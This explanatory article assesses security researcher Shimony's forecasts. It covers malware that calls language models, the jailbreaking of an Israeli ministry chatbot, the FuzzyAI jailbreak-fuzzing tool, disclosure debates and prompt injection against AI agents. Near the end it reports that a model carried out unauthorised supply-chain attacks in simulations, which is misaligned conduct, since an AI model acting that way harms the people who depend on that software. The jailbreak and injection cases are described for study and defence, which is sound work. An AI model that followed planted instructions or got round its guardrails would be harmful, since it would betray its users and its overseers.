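| LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL | June–July 2025 | Commands for collecting documents and system information | Real attacks on Ukraine |
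| PROMPTFLUX | June 2025 | New versions of the malware's own code | Experiment |
| PROMPTLOCK | 2025 | Scripts for stealing and encrypting files | Proof of concept |
| QUIETVAULT | 2025 | Help in searching a machine for passwords and similar secrets | Real attacks |
| HONESTCUE | September 2025 | Code that downloads and starts more malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | By May 2026 | Taps and swipes on an Android phone | Unclear |
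| CLOSEDQUORUM | September 2026 | A choice of what to do next | No confirmed attacks |

LAMEHUG is the clearest case of a real attack. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported it in July 2025. Markovic (2026) describes it in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* as the earliest known malware with AI built in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributed the attacks to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. The program appears to generate images while it gets commands from Qwen, a Chinese language model hosted on the platform Hugging Face.

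LAMEHUG is also written in Python, which Hutchins had dismissed as impractical for Windows malware. Like Shimony's design, it connects to a model while running, but it executes the commands it receives without checking them.

PROMPTFLUX comes closer to the polymorphism that Shimony and Tsarfati described. One version was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its entire code every hour. But in the samples Google examined, some features were unfinished and the author had switched off the function that would update the program. Google judged that the malware couldn't yet compromise a victim's device, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google found it among files uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, where the author was probably testing whether antivirus programs could detect it.

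HONESTCUE is the closest match to the 2023 design. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that the malware requests code from Gemini and runs it in memory, leaving no copy of that code on the disk. Google suspected that a single developer or small group with modest skills was behind it. Google also noted that the requests look harmless out of context, so a model has little reason to refuse them. Shimony had made a similar point on the podcast, saying that Grammarly inserts code into other programs to correct people's grammar and that the combination of such techniques makes a program malicious.

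Some attackers use AI to disguise malware before they deploy it. Google's May 2026 report described two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers with suspected links to Russia had used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model had written large amounts of pointless code to hide the malicious parts. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. The malware doesn't need to contact a model for its disguise, so Shimony's red flag would not reveal it. For disguise alone, this seems more practical than the 2023 design.

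CLOSEDQUORUM goes further than Shimony and Tsarfati's demonstration in that it doesn't need orders from the attacker's server. Researchers at the security company Cisco Talos found that it has up to four commercial AI models choose from a fixed menu of actions, then carries out the most popular choice. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, notes that the public sample contains dummy credentials and that Talos has not confirmed any use in real attacks. He adds that the model providers could interrupt such malware by refusing its requests or closing its accounts, which is much the same weakness Hutchins saw in 2023.

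The best available count suggests that malware of this kind is still rare outside laboratories. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) covers 405 samples with some connection to AI, examined for Unit 42, whose parent company now owns CyberArk. Only 12 had appeared on customers' protected machines, and the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. McBroom concluded that "the AI component does not evade detection", which contradicts the boldest claim of the 2023 post.

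The study covers only one vendor's customers, and that vendor sells the products that did the blocking. The sample is so broad that it includes malware that merely borrowed the name of an AI product. SecurityWeek reported that Unit 42 searched for the samples by file hash, a fingerprint of a file's exact contents. That method can miss malware that rewrites its own file, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to do. It would work better against a program like ChattyCaty, whose file on disk stays the same.

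## What has he said about AI threats, and how has it held up?

Shimony's main forecasts about AI security have held up well. Guardrails, the training and filters meant to stop a language model from giving harmful output, have become much stronger, but researchers still get past them. Models now find software flaws. Attackers have started to target AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act as well as answer. His team's claims about its own work call for more caution.

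Most of his known views come from two episodes of CyberArk's podcast, released in February 2023 and February 2025. The host works for CyberArk and rarely challenged him. His views on events since April 2025, when he and his colleague Shai Dvash published a post, are unknown.

| Subject | February 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Must get stronger, but people will still get round them | Much stronger, but every model he tested had given way at some point |
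| Cost of guardrails | A chatbot that refuses too much is useless | Each one can add about a second to a reply, and more computing costs |
| Standards | Vendors should develop one for the use of chatbots | Security testing of AI is "still in its infancy" |
| AI for defenders | Models may search whole code collections for bugs and patch them | His team is exploring how models can find flaws in operating systems |
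| Jobs | Content creators and some programmers may have to change field | No forecast |
| Consciousness | Not a concern | No known comment |
| AI agents | Not discussed | One compromised model can mislead a whole chain |

### The Ministry of Labor chatbot

Israel's Ministry of Labor had put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about workers' rights, such as whether an employer may dismiss someone called up for reserve duty. In *Operation Grandma*, Shimony and Dvash (2024) described how they got it to write basic programs for encrypting files and recording keystrokes. The chatbot refused their first request, so they used a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce what its guardrails should block. They had found the method on social media.

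The two researchers admitted that the programs were poor. They also got the chatbot to repeat passages of law from its reference material and give the location of a file on a Windows computer, but called these findings "not groundbreaking".

Later accounts were more dramatic. Shahaf reported in *Israeli researchers convinced government AI to teach them* that the chatbot had explained how to build a bomb. In CyberArk's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AI* (2024), the head of CyberArk Labs said that the test had exposed the code running the chatbot. The original post shows neither result, and none of the three accounts describes a leak of personal data. The test did show that an organisation can't rely on a chatbot to stick to the subject it was built for. According to Shahaf, the ministry later blocked the method.

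An improved version of the jailbreak worked on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and several other models, and only Anthropic's Claude resisted it. But in February 2025, Shimony announced that he had jailbroken Claude 3.7, and that it had taken him less time than the previous version, according to Channel Insider's *CyberArk Jailbreaks Claude 3.7, Shows AI Security Challenge* (2025).

### FuzzyAI

Shimony's team began work on FuzzyAI, a tool for finding jailbreaks automatically, at the start of 2024, with partial funding from the Israel Innovation Authority. His colleagues on the project included Dvash, Mark Cherp, Niv Rabin and Nil Ashkenazi. *Nil Ashkenazi*, an RSA Conference speaker biography, also mentions Ashkenazi's role. CyberArk released the tool as open-source software on 11 December 2024.

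FuzzyAI applies fuzzing, which Shimony had previously used on drivers, to language models. The user chooses a model and a request the model should refuse. FuzzyAI rewrites the request using various attack methods, sends the new versions to the model and checks the answers. A driver that fails a fuzzing test often crashes, but a jailbroken model just answers, so FuzzyAI needs a classifier (a separate program or model) to judge whether the answer is harmful. Shimony and Dvash acknowledged that such judgements about language can't be fully consistent.

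Dvash told Channel Insider (*CyberArk Launches FuzzyAI to Test AI Models for Security Risks*, 2024) that FuzzyAI was mainly for developers, who could test a model while building it into their company's software. They would still have to fix whatever it found. Shimony also thought the part that rewrites requests might turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so that a model could give a useful answer instead of refusing.

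He said the hardest part of the project was checking which published attacks worked. The team read hundreds of academic papers and could not reproduce many of the results. Some researchers admitted they couldn't reproduce them either, and others never replied. Shimony named no papers and gave no failure rate, so outsiders can't check his account. He partly blamed the models' randomness, since the same input can produce different answers. In April 2025, he and Dvash criticised papers for testing outdated models and withholding details. Vendors may also have blocked some attacks before his team tried them.

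CyberArk's own publicity had similar shortcomings. CyberArk (2024) announced that FuzzyAI had "jailbroken every major tested AI model", but gave no success rates. Two months later, Shimony explained that the team had succeeded with every model "at least at some point in time", and that this didn't make them all easy to exploit today. Customers can't tell from the announcement how often attacks succeed, how long they take or whether they still work.

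The answers also vary in how dangerous they are. One of the team's usual test questions was how to make a petrol bomb, which is already widely known. But anyone can run FuzzyAI and measure its success rate, which was not possible with the papers that withheld their methods.

### Should CyberArk have released it?

Shimony argued that defenders needed to find weaknesses before attackers did. He told Channel Insider that researchers could help make models more resistant to jailbreaks by producing them. Dvash said that no single team could keep up with all the new models, so the project needed outside contributors. Many of the attacks were already public. By Shimony's count, a determined attacker could read more than 500 papers on jailbreaking.

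But FuzzyAI collects the methods in one package, which an attacker can use as easily as a developer. It also includes methods the team invented, which Shimony considered among the most effective. When the podcast's host asked about responsible use, Shimony replied that the team had "built in guardrails to ensure ethical use" and did not support malicious use. He didn't say what the guardrails were, and they seem unlikely to do much, because the tool has to send harmful requests to work. According to Ecosyste.ms, the project has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows use for any purpose.

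On the 2025 podcast, Shimony described a jailbreak that still worked on several popular models in his team's latest tests. He didn't mention reporting it to the vendors, and said he had received no direct feedback on FuzzyAI from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He had been more careful with the Group Policy flaw, which he kept quiet about until Microsoft fixed it.

In fairness, many AI companies made reporting difficult. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. By September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had launched programmes that reward people for reporting ways round their safeguards. Two British government bodies supported the idea, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard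 Bypass Threats*. But almost a year later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) said that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, and that companies can usually fix one once they know about it.

Publishing an attack doesn't guarantee a fix. Futurism reported that researchers found a jailbreak still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery.

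The release was probably justified, since much of the material was public and developers needed a way to test their products. Shimony could still have withheld working jailbreaks until the vendors had had time to respond.

### Are jailbreaks harder to fix than Windows flaws?

Shimony said in 2025 that a Windows bug is effectively closed once Microsoft patches it, but an AI company that blocks one jailbreak still leaves room for others. He added that a protection that works today may fail next month.

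Shimony overstated a real difference between Windows bugs and jailbreaks. A Windows bug is in a particular piece of code, so Microsoft can repair it and check the repair. No single line of code in a language model causes a jailbreak, and a slightly different wording may get past a fix. But patching one Windows bug doesn't prevent the next one either. Attackers were still redirecting Windows Defender's file operations in 2026, seven years after Shimony reported a Defender flaw. Defenders in both fields have had to add protections that make a whole type of attack harder.

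The best independent evidence on guardrails is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. That meets a stricter standard than CyberArk's claim, which would be true if each model gave a single forbidden answer.

Bypassing AI guardrails had become much harder. An expert needed 10 minutes and an already public attack to get one leading system to answer requests about the misuse of biology. Doing the same with a system released six months later took more than seven hours and a new attack. Shimony was therefore right in 2023 to expect that guardrails would get stronger but that people could still bypass them.

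Progress against jailbreaks has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, put the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, partly because companies have put more effort into biology. The institute also suggested that requests with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without making a model less helpful.

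This adds to Shimony's point about excessive filtering. Strict guardrails block few legitimate requests when hardly anyone has a good reason to ask the question, but they block more when the request is for computer code because, as Shimony had pointed out, ordinary programs use many of the same techniques as malware.

In a LinkedIn post in February 2025, he also wrote that some vendors leaned towards safer models while others put usability first, possibly at the public's expense. A test reported by Fortune (2025) that month supports him. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreaks on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all of them worked. Other leading models resisted at least some. The AI Security Institute later found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, and concluded that the developer's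 effort mattered most.

DeepSeek R1 is also an open-weight model, so people can download it and run their own copies. Shimony's comparison with Windows was too mild in this case, because the developer can't patch those copies and users can cheaply remove the model's refusal training.

Even the best-protected AI systems remain vulnerable. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in May that the institute had found another universal jailbreak, which produced forbidden cybersecurity content for every request tested.

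### AI agents

By 2025, Shimony considered agents one of the biggest risks. He was especially concerned about systems in which one model makes decisions or takes actions based on another's output. He told CyberArk's podcast that if an attacker compromises one part, "the entire system can be manipulated".

In their April 2025 post, he and Dvash gave the example of an agent that checks legal contracts. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the agent follows it and approves fraudulent contracts. They traced this to a jailbreak, but it is better described as prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction in a document as if it came from the user. Approving a contract is a normal part of the agent's job, so even excellent guardrails against harmful content, such as questions about bombs, might not block the attack.

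Events soon supported the general warning. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, described how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, followed instructions in a planted file and installed malware. The attack resembles the DLL hijacking that Shimony had argued about with Microsoft, which also involved the Downloads folder. In both cases, a trusted program uses a file that an attacker put where the program will look.

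A compromise of an AI agent can also last. Check Point Research (2026) described a real intrusion in which the attacker had jailbroken an agent and stored the new rules in a project file. Later sessions picked up the rules automatically, so the attacker didn't have to repeat the jailbreak. But this attacker used the agent to carry out an attack, whereas Shimony was worried about companies' own agents being compromised.

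The closest match to his warning comes from Zenity Labs, which in February 2026 reported attacks between agents on Moltbook, a live network for AI agents. Still, a chain of agents doesn't have to fail as a whole. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system's design can contain a vulnerability or amplify it, depending on choices such as which tools each agent may use and how agents delegate work to each other.

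In his known interviews and articles, Shimony always assumed that a person was trying to misuse or deceive the model, and he did not discuss the risk of a model carrying out attacks without authorisation. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had done this in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. It carried out supply-chain attacks, which are attacks through software that other people rely on. Better protection against jailbreaks would not solve this problem.

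### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

In early 2023, Shimony imagined asking ChatGPT to go through a whole collection of code and find bugs for him to fix. He thought a model might eventually write the patches as well. He called the future exciting but "a tad bit scary".

The first part has clearly come true. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, argued in 2026 that language models find flaws about as well as most security researchers, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. Anyone can run these models, so he no longer considers a vulnerability report special. The hard part now is working out which reported flaws are real and affect users.

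Developers have not fixed flaws as quickly as people have found them. The 2026 release of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, came out two months later than usual. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, attributed the delay mainly to the number of flaws people had reported using AI. In an article that Schneier (2026) shared in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, the policy expert Melissa Hathaway similarly argued that AI was changing the balance between finding flaws and repairing them.

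That imbalance may be temporary, because defenders can use the same models to sort reports and write patches. But in the meantime it benefits attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw. Google has already described criminals who used AI to find one.

### Standards, jobs and consciousness

Shimony wanted vendors to develop "some kind of a standard" for using chatbots in the workplace and elsewhere, but didn't say what it should require. More than three years later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote that numerous efforts to establish shared standards for agents were under way, so companies had taken up the idea but not finished the work.

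His comments on jobs are also hard to test, since he gave no numbers or dates. He thought content creators were most exposed, because ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E already produced good results. He also thought programmers might struggle, and said ChatGPT was already saving him a lot of time even though he wasn't a full-time programmer.

Shimony said in 2023 that he wasn't concerned about AI becoming sentient and didn't think that was happening then, though he expected the technology to develop "quite fast". But in Shahaf's article, one of Shimony's colleagues on the FuzzyAI project called AI "a type of consciousness". Neither of them explained why they held their view.
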